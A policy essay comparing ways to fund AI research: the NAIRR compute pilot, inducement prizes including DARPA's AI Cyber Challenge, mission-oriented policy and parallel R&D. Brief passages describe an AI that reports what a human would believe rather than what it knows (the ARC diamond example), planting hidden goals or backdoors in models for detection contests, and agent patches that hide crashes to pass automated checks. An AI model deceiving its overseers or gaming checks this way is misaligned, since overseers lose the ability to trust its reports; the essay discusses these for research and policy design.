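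Machine time may also be less of a bottleneck than it looks. EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* (2025) reports that early evaluations of NAIRR found users struggling, and lists complicated job scheduling, software problems and a lack of support at their own institutions among the common obstacles. Pittsburgh responded by assigning a staff expert to each of its 30 projects. This helps justify NSF's decision to spend its hub money on people, though somebody still has to buy the computers. Compute grants also don't pay researchers' salaries, so they are not much use to a team that has lost its staff. NSF cancelled many ordinary grants from April 2025, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics.

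### Who benefits from the companies' gifts?

Critics can fairly ask whether a program like this subsidizes chip and cloud companies. Nearly all the GPUs on NAIRR's list are Nvidia's, and every hub will have to buy or rent hardware. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to support hub participants.

In the NAIRR pilot, much of the support came from companies. NSF lists contributions including $30 million from Nvidia, $24 million of it in cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By the end of March 2025, companies had supported 172 projects and federal agencies had supported 266, with some overlap. These gifts also work as marketing, since students who learn on a company's platform may keep using it. NAIRR limits this effect a little by including machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and other makers of unusual AI chips.

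Dependence on donors seems a bigger worry than subsidy. Dahan and colleagues report that the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause" by January 2026. Researchers can't plan a project around computing capacity that depends on a donor's marketing budget. Companies that supply much of the capacity also have some influence over what outsiders study, even if they never use that influence.

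### Thin slices and slow machines

NAIRR gives 800 projects a small share of compute each, but at its present size it would achieve very little by concentrating that compute in one project. If NSF gave every H100-class GPU on its list to one team for a year, the team would end up with a model well behind the companies' best, and hundreds of other projects would get nothing. This estimate doesn't apply to pooling a whole country's private and public compute in one project. Antypas thinks researchers may need to form consortia for the largest jobs. A few awards of a million GPU-hours or more would let academics test whether a safety technique or a new architecture still works on larger models, and NAIRR would still have plenty left for small projects.

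Delay is harder to fix. Congress asked for a study in 2020, the first 35 projects got access in May 2024, and the permanent center came more than two years after that. Horizon, a new Texas supercomputer that NSF funded in 2024, was due to start operating in 2026 with a hundred times the AI capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system when Bates was writing. That increase is less impressive than it sounds because Frontera has only 360 GPUs, all of an old type. By the time a public machine opens, companies have usually ordered the next generation of chips.

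NSF can work faster when it adds to existing systems. San Diego's H100s came as a supplement to a machine it already ran, so no one had to design a new one. The hubs may also rent cloud computing. For much of the research that suits NAIRR, old chips are only a minor problem. An H100 can still run an open model and record its internal workings in 2026, and an interpretability team would probably rather have two of them now than ten better ones in 2029.

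## When do prizes and challenges work?

NAIRR gives researchers computing time whether or not their projects succeed, while a prize sponsor pays only for success. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes, reviewed the research on them and found plenty of supportive theory but little solid evidence. The finding is credible because it goes against the interests of an organization that earns its income from prizes.

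### Who pays when a project fails

Suppose a government offers $10 million for a program that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and ten equally good teams enter. Each has at best a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a team that cares only about the money should spend no more than $1 million. If all ten fail, the government pays nothing, whereas giving each team a $1 million grant would have cost it $10 million whether or not any team succeeded.

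A prize also saves the sponsor from guessing who will succeed. Teams usually know their own ideas better than a review panel does, and a team with a bad idea has little reason to spend its own money on it. Outsiders whom a panel would reject can enter. But a good team with no savings or investors can't enter, and Heidi Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* adds that academics may be able to compete only if another funder already supports their work. Competitors also have a reason to keep useful findings secret until the contest ends.

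Advocates often mention the Ansari X Prize, which paid $10 million in 2004 for the first private spacecraft to reach 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. The competing teams together spent more than $100 million. The sponsor got a bargain, but society did only if the losers' work was worth something too. Challenge Works summarizes a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, who warned that rivals may duplicate each other's research and together spend more than the invention is worth. The X Prize teams spent far more than the prize alone could justify, so most of them probably wanted publicity, investors or future customers.

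An advance purchase commitment is a sponsor's promise to subsidize purchases of a product that doesn't exist yet or that its makers have no reason to sell to poor customers. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. In Williams's illustration, a poor country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15. The developer gets the subsidy only if countries choose to buy the vaccine, and in return it agrees to a low long-run price.

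| | Grant | Prize | Advance purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sponsor pays | Before or during the work | When a team delivers the result | When customers buy the product |
| Who loses money if the research fails | The sponsor | The entrants | The developers |
| What the sponsor has to know in advance | Which applicants are good | How to define and check success | What customers need and roughly what it is worth |
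| Main weakness | Paying for work that leads nowhere | Entrants neglect whatever the judges don't measure | The sponsor may set the wrong price |

Many economists think prizes are a poor way to fund basic research because nobody can describe an unexpected discovery in advance. Even when a sponsor can describe most of what it wants, entrants may ignore the rest. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag modeled this problem in 2018 and, according to Challenge Works, found that sponsors do better if winners also keep their patents, because a team that hopes to sell its invention has a reason to make it reliable and easy to use.

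### Evidence from ploughs and programmers

The best historical evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held annual contests for farm inventions from 1839 to 1939. More than 15,000 inventions competed for nearly 2,000 awards. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) compared the society's prizes with British patents. Williams reports that, among patents valuable enough for their owners to renew, doubling the prize money was associated with a 4 percent increase in patents, and one extra medal was associated with an increase of about 20 percent.

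The effects were especially large when the society chose subjects by strict rotation. This supports the view that the prizes caused the increase, because a sponsor that always picked fashionable subjects would see more patents in them anyway. Part of the increase came from inventors who switched from other work, so the country gained less than the figures suggest. Challenge Works's summary of the historical data, that prizes spur activity without reducing innovation elsewhere, slightly overstates what this study found.

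Williams also describes a study of Japan's Meiji era, in which mostly non-cash prizes raised patenting by about 30 percent. In a randomized experiment that Williams describes, more than 500 elite programmers spent ten days on a problem from NASA, and a $1,000 cash prize nearly doubled their performance. These results make it fairly likely that prizes can get people to invent more. They are much weaker evidence about expensive research, because Victorian workshops and individual programmers could afford to enter even if they lost.

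### Three prizes that went wrong

In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds a year later, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the winning model by 1997. Sales fell short, probably because the price was high, and Whirlpool never collected the prize. The contest failed to get efficient refrigerators into many homes, but the sales condition kept the sponsors from paying for a product that few people wanted.

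The Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million in 1994 for a quick test for gonorrhea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents and be simple enough for health workers with a primary education and two hours of training. Nobody won the prize. Williams cites the view that the foundation set too many requirements, though a larger prize might also have helped.

The Archon X Prize for Genomics offered $10 million to a team that could sequence 100 human genomes in ten days for less than $10,000 each. Williams pointed out that companies were already investing in faster sequencing before the prize existed, so even if a team had won, that would not have shown that the prize made a difference. The X Prize Foundation cancelled the contest in 2013 because sequencing costs were falling so quickly without it. ARIA dropped its machine-learning award for much the same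 reason.

### DARPA's earlier challenges

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle covered even eight miles, and DARPA awarded no prize. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million. The team's leader later started Google's self-driving car project. The competition made driverless vehicles look possible about two decades after DARPA began work on one for the Army, but the teams also benefited from years of grant-funded research and much better computers.

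DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking tournament without human players. Seven computer systems spent more than eight hours attacking each other's software and repairing their own. According to DARPA (2016), the top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. The organizers wrote special software for the event, which made flaws easier to plant and count but made it hard to know how well the systems would do on ordinary programs.

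### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams had to build systems that would find and fix software flaws without human help. The organizers planted the flaws, most of them modeled on old ones, in real open-source software such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark.

DARPA paid the $29.5 million in prizes in three stages. In March 2024, seven small businesses received $1 million each to develop their systems, according to DARPA (2024). These awards replaced a planned track of ordinary research funding. That August, 42 teams competed in a semifinal, and the top seven won $2 million each. In the final a year later, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

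DARPA had therefore paid out $21 million, or 71 percent of the prize money, before the final. Paying early weakened the sponsor's usual protection against failure, but it funded teams that couldn't finance themselves. Trail of Bits, a small security company that came second, won money at all three stages, for a total of $6 million.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final ($50,000 per team), and that Microsoft donated credits for the semifinal. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

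To accept a prize, teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software. This lets the public keep using the systems it helped fund, but it also removes some of the incentive that Galasso and colleagues recommend, because a team that gives its system away has less to gain from making it easy to use. DARPA and ARPA-H partly made up for this with another $1.4 million for teams that integrate their systems into important software.

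In the final, a team could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a fix, because developers care more about fixes. It also earned points for assessing automated warnings correctly and for matching each fix to the right flaw. Most points lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organizers multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team therefore lost almost nothing at 90 percent accuracy and about 6 percent of its score at 50 percent accuracy.

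### One result, two sets of percentages

Of the 63 flaws planted in the final, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). DARPA initially counted 70 planted flaws and announced rates of 77 and 61 percent, which Axios and others repeated. It corrected the rates after the contest's administrator found the miscount.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the final, leaves out five challenges that the organizers didn't score because those challenges lacked the test programs needed to run them. That may explain the seven missing flaws. If so, 63 is the fairer total, since no team could have scored on the other seven. DARPA's corrected announcement still mistakenly says the teams patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified. The 43 flaws they patched are 68 percent of all 63, but 80 percent of the 54 they found.

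All these rates combine the work of seven systems, while a hospital or a software project would probably use one. Trail of Bits (2025) says its system found 28 flaws and patched 19, which is at most 44 and 30 percent of the planted flaws. The combined rates for the semifinal were 37 and 25 percent. The improvement from the semifinal to the final is impressive, but the final used different software and looser rules, under which teams no longer had to find a flaw themselves to get credit for patching it.

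The systems also found real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. DARPA reported 18 flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. These discoveries are some of the best evidence from the contest because they show that the systems' skills weren't limited to flaws designed for a test.

DARPA's comparison of its cost of about $152 per task with rewards for human bug hunters, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, is misleading. Andrew Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* counts any successful submission as a task, including a judgment about someone else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $2,100 per patch. Those costs are still low for skilled security work, but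 they leave out two years of salaries.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored 393 points, and Trail of Bits scored 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The final ran for about 143 hours in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase, and the system from Theori, another security company, stopped after the fourth. Another team found many flaws but got few points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them.

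Theori lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, about 9 points behind Trail of Bits. Without those penalties, it would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

About half the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 in laboratory tests using fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until it crashes. They think a system that applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The teams' AI methods still mattered, since their systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. The study was written by a consortium that included members of the winning team and one of the contest's organizers, so it may be biased in the contest's favor, but it reports the failures in detail.

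The contest's judges checked whether a patch stopped the known attacks and passed the program's tests, but a patch can do both and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, to patch the same flaws, and then had reviewers read the patches. About 38 percent of those that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The contestants' patches had similar problems, though mostly at lower rates, so some of DARPA's 43 patches may be wrong too.

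The organizers also gave every team the test programs and build tools that a system would normally have to set up itself. Teams couldn't attack each other's patches, though such attacks might have exposed bad ones. ARIA plans something closer to such attacks in its Arena. Because the contest's logs served mainly for live scoring, researchers often can't work out why a system missed a particular flaw.

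### Have newer models overtaken the results?

The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which AI companies have since replaced several times. Claude Code, a general-purpose system running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came fairly close to the finalists' specialized systems at patching. It correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in model fees, while the seven teams together patched 43. Claude Code had several attempts at each flaw, and the researchers gave it the inputs that triggered the flaws, so it skipped much of the work.

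By 2026, Patrick Hulin had used a general model to find an obscure flaw in Lean's kernel, a carefully built program. The 2025 scores are therefore almost certainly a poor guide to what AI can now do in cybersecurity. Running current models on the same 63 flaws would be a more direct test, but it is harder to do because DARPA promised to publish the challenges, and newer models may have seen the answers in training.

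The parts that have lasted best are probably those outside the model, such as the tools that build a program, sort duplicate reports and check that a patch works. Teams can connect a newer model to them. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that the released systems ran on large cloud clusters and are hard for individual developers to use. They also say that most teams had little reason to try open models, although volunteers might need a cheaper system that they can inspect.

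DARPA could have tied more of the prize money to whether patches were used. For example, it could have held back $5 million and paid teams for each patch that the software's maintainers accepted over the next two years. The refrigerator contest shows why that might help, and maintainers would have caught many of the faulty patches that automatic tests let through. But teams would have had to wait for their money, which is hard on small companies.

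### A prize for an alignment problem

Prizes are well suited to finding software flaws because an input usually either triggers a flaw or doesn't. It is much harder to check whether an AI system is honest. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

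The center's example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on questions whose answers they know. An AI that reports what it knows would get full marks on those questions, but so would an AI that gives whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe. The two would disagree only when someone had fooled the camera, and then the owners couldn't tell which was right.

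There was no test to pick a winner, so entrants submitted written training strategies, and the center's researchers tried to describe a situation in which each would fail. The center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 smaller awards, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem or won the top amount.

In effect, the center acted as a grant-maker, paying for ideas that its own researchers judged promising. The money was probably well spent, because it attracted many new people to an obscure problem within weeks. But this approach wouldn't scale well. With $100 million at stake, entrants would have a strong incentive to write whatever the judges found convincing, and the judges would have no experiment to settle disputes.

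A sponsor can get around part of this problem by planting the answer, as DARPA did with software flaws and IARPA did with backdoors in TrojAI. It could train models to have hidden goals, give them to competing teams and pay whoever finds the most goals with the fewest false alarms. But it would be hard to know whether the winning method also works on goals that nobody planted. The AI Cyber Challenge could make that check for software because the competing systems also found real flaws, and a developer can confirm a flaw once a system has pointed to it. There is no equally good way to confirm that a model has a hidden goal nobody planted.

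A prize for AGI itself would be even harder to judge, because definitions of AGI vary widely. Few organizations could afford to enter, and any likely prize would be small compared with the profits they already expect. A government would do better to offer prizes for tests and defensive tools, which a small team can build if the AI companies give it access to their models.

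## Which national AI goals can be run as missions?

A government that wants "AI leadership" must decide exactly what to fund, as a prize sponsor does, but on a much larger scale. Mission-oriented innovation policy organizes public research and purchasing around a stated goal, such as landing on the moon, instead of a scientific field or an industry. Economists disagree about which goals suit this approach.

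### Mazzucato's case for missions

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is the best-known advocate of missions. In *Missions* (2018), a report for the European Commission, she argues that innovation has a direction as well as a rate, and that governments should help choose it. Missions fall between challenges like protecting the oceans, which are too broad to act on, and single research projects, which are too narrow to matter much. A mission for a plastic-free ocean, for example, would need separate projects on new materials, recycling, waste collection and the health effects of microplastics.

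She sets five criteria. A mission should matter to a large part of the public. It should have a deadline and a measurable target. It should be ambitious but feasible, and pay for research that companies probably wouldn't do otherwise. It should involve several disciplines, industries and kinds of organization. Finally, it should be open to several solutions, some of which will fail. The government chooses the problem, but the rest of the approach is distributed. The government supports rival solutions with a mix of grants, prizes and purchasing, releases money in stages as teams reach milestones, and can end a mission that is clearly out of reach.

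Economists usually justify public research as a way to correct market failures, such as companies' reluctance to pay for knowledge that their rivals can use. Mazzucato thinks governments can also create markets, because companies invest where they expect growth and a credible public goal can show them where to expect it. She was writing about Europe when business investment was weak, and AI investors don't need that encouragement. Her point that governments can steer investment applies much better to AI, because investors have less reason to pay for safety research or for securing software that volunteers give away.

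One of her own examples shows how hard it is to pick a good target. She praises Germany's energy transition, which aims to cut carbon emissions, for its clear targets, including an end to nuclear power by 2022. Germany nearly met that deadline, closing its last reactors in April 2023. But nuclear power stations emit almost no carbon, so closing them made it harder to cut emissions.

### One customer and one technical target

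*Technology policy and global warming*, by the innovation policy scholars David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, calls proposals for a Manhattan Project or Apollo program on climate change "wrongheaded". In both of the original projects, a federal agency designed, funded and managed the work, wanted one specific technology, and was effectively its only customer, so nobody had to persuade households to buy it.

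Clean energy needs millions of buyers, each of whom compares a new, expensive and unproven machine with one that already works. Most inventions are unreliable at first and improve partly because people use them, so adoption is part of development.

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) add in *Public R&D and social challenges* that the Manhattan and Apollo programs ended when they reached their technical objectives, while most of today's problems need decades of work. They don't reject missions altogether, and compare several kinds. The Defense Department usually buys and uses the weapons whose development it funds, while in agriculture the government pays for research that private farmers may or may not adopt.

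American farm research is a useful precedent because states, universities and local research stations set many of its priorities, so they could adapt their work to different crops, soils and climates. Mowery and colleagues report that farm research received 39 percent of federal research spending in 1940, and that every study they know of found high returns.

Mazzucato cites both of these works and largely agrees with them. She calls the moon landing "mainly a technical feat" and wants today's missions to deal with politics, regulation and behavior too. The remaining disagreement is about how much a single stated goal helps when thousands of independent buyers decide the outcome.

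### Capture and flattering evaluations

A more hostile group of critics thinks missions usually fail. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, draw seven lessons from a book of case studies that they edited:

- Missions can't solve "wicked" problems, which have no agreed definition or solution.
- Politicians and agencies pursue their own interests.
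- Companies lobby for the money and bend the mission to suit themselves.
- Policymakers lack the information to design missions well.
- Missions distort competition.
- Public support encourages recipients to take careless risks.
- Missions ignore what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

Instead of missions, Henrekson and colleagues want governments to set fair rules and let entrepreneurs experiment.

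Industry capture is a serious risk for an AI mission. Few people outside the leading companies understand frontier models well enough to design a national program, and those companies would receive most of the contracts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission intended the contracts for them in its 2024 recommendation.

In the book's chapter *A Public Choice Perspective on Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, Björnemalm, Sandström and Åkesson test how honestly agencies report on themselves, using 33 annual reports from three Swedish innovation agencies over ten years. They found 654 mentions of evaluations, 84 percent of them positive, 12 percent neutral and 4 percent negative. A good agency would also receive mostly good evaluations, so the percentages alone do little to prove biased reporting. The more damaging finding is that the agencies often ignored research that reached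 more critical conclusions.

The case studies are weaker evidence against missions in general, because they are not a random sample. Two of the three in Henrekson and colleagues' closing chapter, American homeownership policy and Sweden's program to build a million homes, were mainly about housing, not new technology. Several of the seven lessons also apply to any agency that gives out money, including an ARPA.

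Mazzucato answered some of these objections in her report, which she wrote six years before the book appeared. In her approach, a government picks a problem rather than a sector or technology, so no single industry should own the mission. She also wants agencies to hire their own experts and publish progress against milestones as it happens. In 2019 she proposed involving citizens in choosing the European Union's missions so that officials could not simply impose them (Science|Business, *Mariana Mazzucato*, 2019).

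Public milestones would help, but evaluation by an agency's own staff is close to what Björnemalm and colleagues distrust. Her answer on costs is less convincing. She thinks standard cost-benefit analysis would stop most bold missions before they began, and that a mission that misses its goal can still partly succeed if it produces enough spin-offs. But almost any large research program produces some, so it is hard to see what would count as a failure by that standard. DARPA's Strategic Computing program, for example, would count as at least a partial success because it helped to develop speech recognition, even though it did not achieve machine intelligence.

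### The case for diffusion

Other critics accept that missions can work but think governments overrate them. In a 1987 essay, the economist Henry Ergas contrasted two kinds of technology policy. The United States, Britain and France had mission-oriented policies, which concentrated public money on a few companies and a few big technologies, often for defense. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden had diffusion-oriented policies. These countries put more effort into technical training, industrial standards and cooperative research, which helped ordinary companies adopt new technology.

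In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), former DARPA program managers John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt make a modern version of the argument, objecting to "ARPAs for everything". Congress had recently created ARPA-H for health and authorized another ARPA for infrastructure. It had authorized one for agriculture in 2018, but that agency still had no funding in January 2024, according to a guide by the Institute for Progress (IFP).

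Paschkewitz and Patt admire DARPA but think the United States already invents well and needs to get better at spreading its inventions. Academics write mostly for other specialists. Venture capitalists want large returns within five to ten years, and most big companies no longer have the central laboratories that used to connect science with products. Paschkewitz and Patt recommend government promises to buy new products and year-long exchanges between universities and industry.

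They also want new institutes modeled on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). In the 1920s and 1930s, NACA's researchers tested designs such as wing shapes and published the results as tables and blueprints that any company's engineers could use. The agency didn't fund the manufacturers directly.

A contributor to *Getting the Most From New ARPAs*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, writes that an ARPA is supposed to deliver technology to an end customer. DARPA's customer is the military, but ARPA-E has no equivalent, which helps explain why its projects can meet their technical goals and still fail commercially.

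Paschkewitz and Patt take their history from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that a country's ability to spread technology through its economy matters more for long-run growth than its ability to make breakthroughs. In the late 1800s, the United States was slower than Europe's great powers to produce innovations but better at putting them to use, and its economy grew rapidly. If AI works the same way, Chessen and Martell are right to expect the country that applies it most widely to gain the most.

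This reading is plausible, but there have been only a few industrial revolutions to test it on, and nineteenth-century America also had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources. Paschkewitz and Patt's claim that China is bad at diffusion is also less certain for AI. The Commission now worries about American users adopting open-weight Chinese models, so those models, at least, seem to spread well abroad.

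Ding's argument also depends on followers being able to buy or copy the leader's technology. If the first developer of AGI could use it to speed up its own research and kept the results secret, being first would matter far more than it did for electricity. Advocates of a race to AGI are in effect betting that this will happen. If they are right, a good diffusion policy would do little to help a country that came second.

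### What happened when the Air Force stopped specifying

The best evidence on how tightly a government should specify what it wants comes from the US Air Force. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives small companies research contracts. Traditionally, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

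In both kinds of competition, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the highest scorers until the money ran out. Companies just above the cutoff were very similar to companies just below it, so any later gap between them was probably due to the award. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

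Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a regular defense contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000, three times as much as open awards. Their only apparent benefit was a better chance of winning another small-business award. Policymakers see this as a drawback, because some companies live on such awards without selling much to the military or anyone else.

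Open competitions also attracted companies that were more likely to have venture capital already (9.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent) and to be near San Francisco, Boston or New York. To check whether the type of company explained the results, Howell and colleagues controlled for age, size and technology, and the advantage of open awards remained. It also appeared among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. For them, an open award raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. Among the conventional competitions, winners patented more when the topic was less specific.

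The venture capital result was the only one that didn't hold up well in the last two checks, so it may depend on which companies apply. The estimates also have wide margins of error. The contract data probably miss some successes, since a company that sold its coating to an aircraft manufacturer instead of the Pentagon might not appear in them. Two of the researchers had ties to the Defense Department. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government adviser for the study.

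Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked because companies knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not considered. An award also let start-ups show investors that a large customer was interested. Their example is Anduril, whose first federal contract was an open award in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in defense contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril already had venture capital, so it might have done well without the award.

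The Air Force study is compatible with some central direction, because the Air Force still chose the purpose and remained the customer. It gave up only the specification, which is roughly what Mazzucato's fifth criterion recommends. Foray and colleagues describe research on six public purchases with a similar result. Buyers tend to do better when they specify how a product must perform and leave the design to suppliers, though they need to understand the technology well to do so.

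The study has little bearing on whether one organization should build AGI, because the awards were tiny. Open competitions also worked best for companies outside the traditional defense industry. A company can offer the Air Force software it already sells to others, and most AI is closer to that software than to nuclear submarines, which have no civilian market.

### Splitting up "AI leadership"

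"AI leadership" covers several goals that need different policies. Mowery and colleagues' comparison with Apollo suggests asking whether officials can measure success and whether there is a single customer. Mazzucato also asks whether companies would do the work anyway, as do Azoulay and colleagues.

| Goal | Can officials measure success? | Is there one customer? | Do companies already do the work? | Suitable instruments |
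|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make models reliable enough for defense | Yes, under stated conditions | Yes, the military | Partly | ARPA program, then military purchasing |
| Secure critical software | Mostly | No | Partly, for customers who pay | Prizes and ARPA programs, plus money for maintenance |
| Avoid surprise from a new technical approach | Not directly | Yes, in effect the government | Very little | Portfolio of ARPA programs, with some large compute grants |
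| Spread AI through the economy | Yes, but there is no finish line | No | Yes, where it pays | Training, shared tests and local advice |
| Reach AGI first | Only with a disputed definition | No | Yes | Private investment or a consolidated project if scaling is enough, a portfolio if it isn't |

### Defense and software

Reliable AI for defense is closest to a traditional mission. The military can say what it needs, test whether it got it and buy the result. Suppose it wants a model that misreads a certain kind of radar image less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that failed once in 1,000 attempts on average would have only a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so a perfect score on those tests would be fairly strong evidence that a model meets the requirement.

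The evidence holds only if battlefield conditions resemble the tests, and an enemy will try to make them differ. A program manager would therefore need to pay a separate team to look for inputs that fool the model, and keep paying it after the military starts using the system. The Air Force results suggest holding developers to strict tests like these but letting them choose their own methods. Several companies could compete with different methods, so this goal doesn't require a single developer.

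A software mission might aim to eliminate memory errors, a common cause of security flaws, from the 100 most widely used open-source libraries by 2030. Officials could check the result, and teams could rewrite code in a safer language, prove it correct or use AI systems to find and repair the errors. It would meet all five of Mazzucato's criteria, though the deadline might be too ambitious.

Adoption would be harder, because thousands of hospitals, utilities and companies would have to install the new versions. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies, says a prize can contribute to a mission but isn't one by itself. By that definition, the AI Cyber Challenge was one instrument for a software mission that nobody has set up. Someone would also have to pay the volunteers who maintain much of this code to review the repairs, and pay some hospitals to install them.

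### Surprise and diffusion

A government can't measure how well it is avoiding surprise, because if nothing surprising happens, the program may have worked or the threat may never have existed. But it can measure progress in each project, such as whether a new architecture matches the transformer at a given size and training cost. The work is early-stage and commercially neglected, which are two of Azoulay and colleagues' conditions for an ARPA program. It needs open calls because officials can't specify an approach that nobody has thought of yet.

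The search for unusual approaches to AI is better treated as an agency's permanent job than as a mission with a deadline. A small budget would fund a lot of this work at first. The hard decision comes when an approach looks promising in small models, because testing it at a larger scale could cost more than the rest of the portfolio combined.

Spreading AI through the economy is easy to measure, for example by the share of small firms that use it and whether their productivity rises. But it has no end date and no single customer. The closest precedent is farm research, in which local institutions adapted general knowledge to local conditions. State universities could do the same for small manufacturers and clinics. NSF's regional AI hubs, which have money for staff and training, are a small step toward this. An institute modeled on NACA could publish tests showing which models work for which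 jobs, since a clinic can't easily find that out for itself.

The case for subsidizing AI use is weaker than for clean energy, because a factory that uses AI well keeps much of the gain, while the benefits of cutting emissions go mostly to other people. Governments could do more where they are the customer. For instance, schools and public health services could promise to buy a tool that meets a published standard, which would give companies a reason to build it.

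### Why AGI is a hard target

Everyone could see whether Apollo had put a man on the moon. AGI has no comparable moment, because models improve gradually and unevenly. Managers might never meet a definition as strict as the Commission's, but they could claim to have met a looser one whenever they liked. They could use a test score instead, but developers would then train for the test, and a high score might not show how well a system does the other things people want from AGI.

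Being first is even harder to judge. American officials could watch Soviet rockets take off, but a rival's best model may be secret, so a country could win or lose the race without knowing it. There would also be no obvious time to stop. The Manhattan Project's technical task ended with a working bomb, while the developer of the first AGI would immediately want to build a better one.

AGI also does badly on Mazzucato's criteria. It clearly matters to the public and is ambitious enough, but it has no agreed measure of success. Private companies are already working on it, so public money might pay for research that would happen anyway. Mazzucato also wants missions that several kinds of solution could achieve, but if scaling up today's models is enough to reach AGI, there is just one main technical path.

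Advocates could reply that a government doesn't need a perfect definition of AGI because it could ask for something narrower, such as an AI system that does a month of engineering research without supervision, or one that can defend military networks against the best human attackers. These would be much better missions than "AGI" because officials could test both, and the government would be a natural first customer. But companies are already pursuing the first, and several competing teams could attempt either one.

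A better argument for consolidation doesn't depend on AGI having a clear endpoint. Supporters can argue that a centralized project would pool scarce chips and engineers, or keep dangerous models under one authority. That argument could be right even if AGI makes a poor mission.

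## Is one pooled project faster than several parallel ones?

Supporters of a single AGI project often say that pooling chips and engineers would make it faster. Economists have studied the trade-off between pooled and parallel projects since the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many rival designs to fund for each new aircraft or missile. Economists at RAND thought the Air Force ran its research too centrally, as Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. They argued that paying for several designs at once could save time and sometimes money.

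### Nelson's fighter planes

Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, later co-wrote the critique of a Manhattan Project for climate change. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he advised the Air Force to fund parallel designs when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example Nelson published in 1961.

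In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of work. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds one prototype, the average cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the average time is 58 months. If it builds two, the chance that both are poor is only 36 percent, so the average cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the plane is ready about seven months sooner on average.

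| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Total if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
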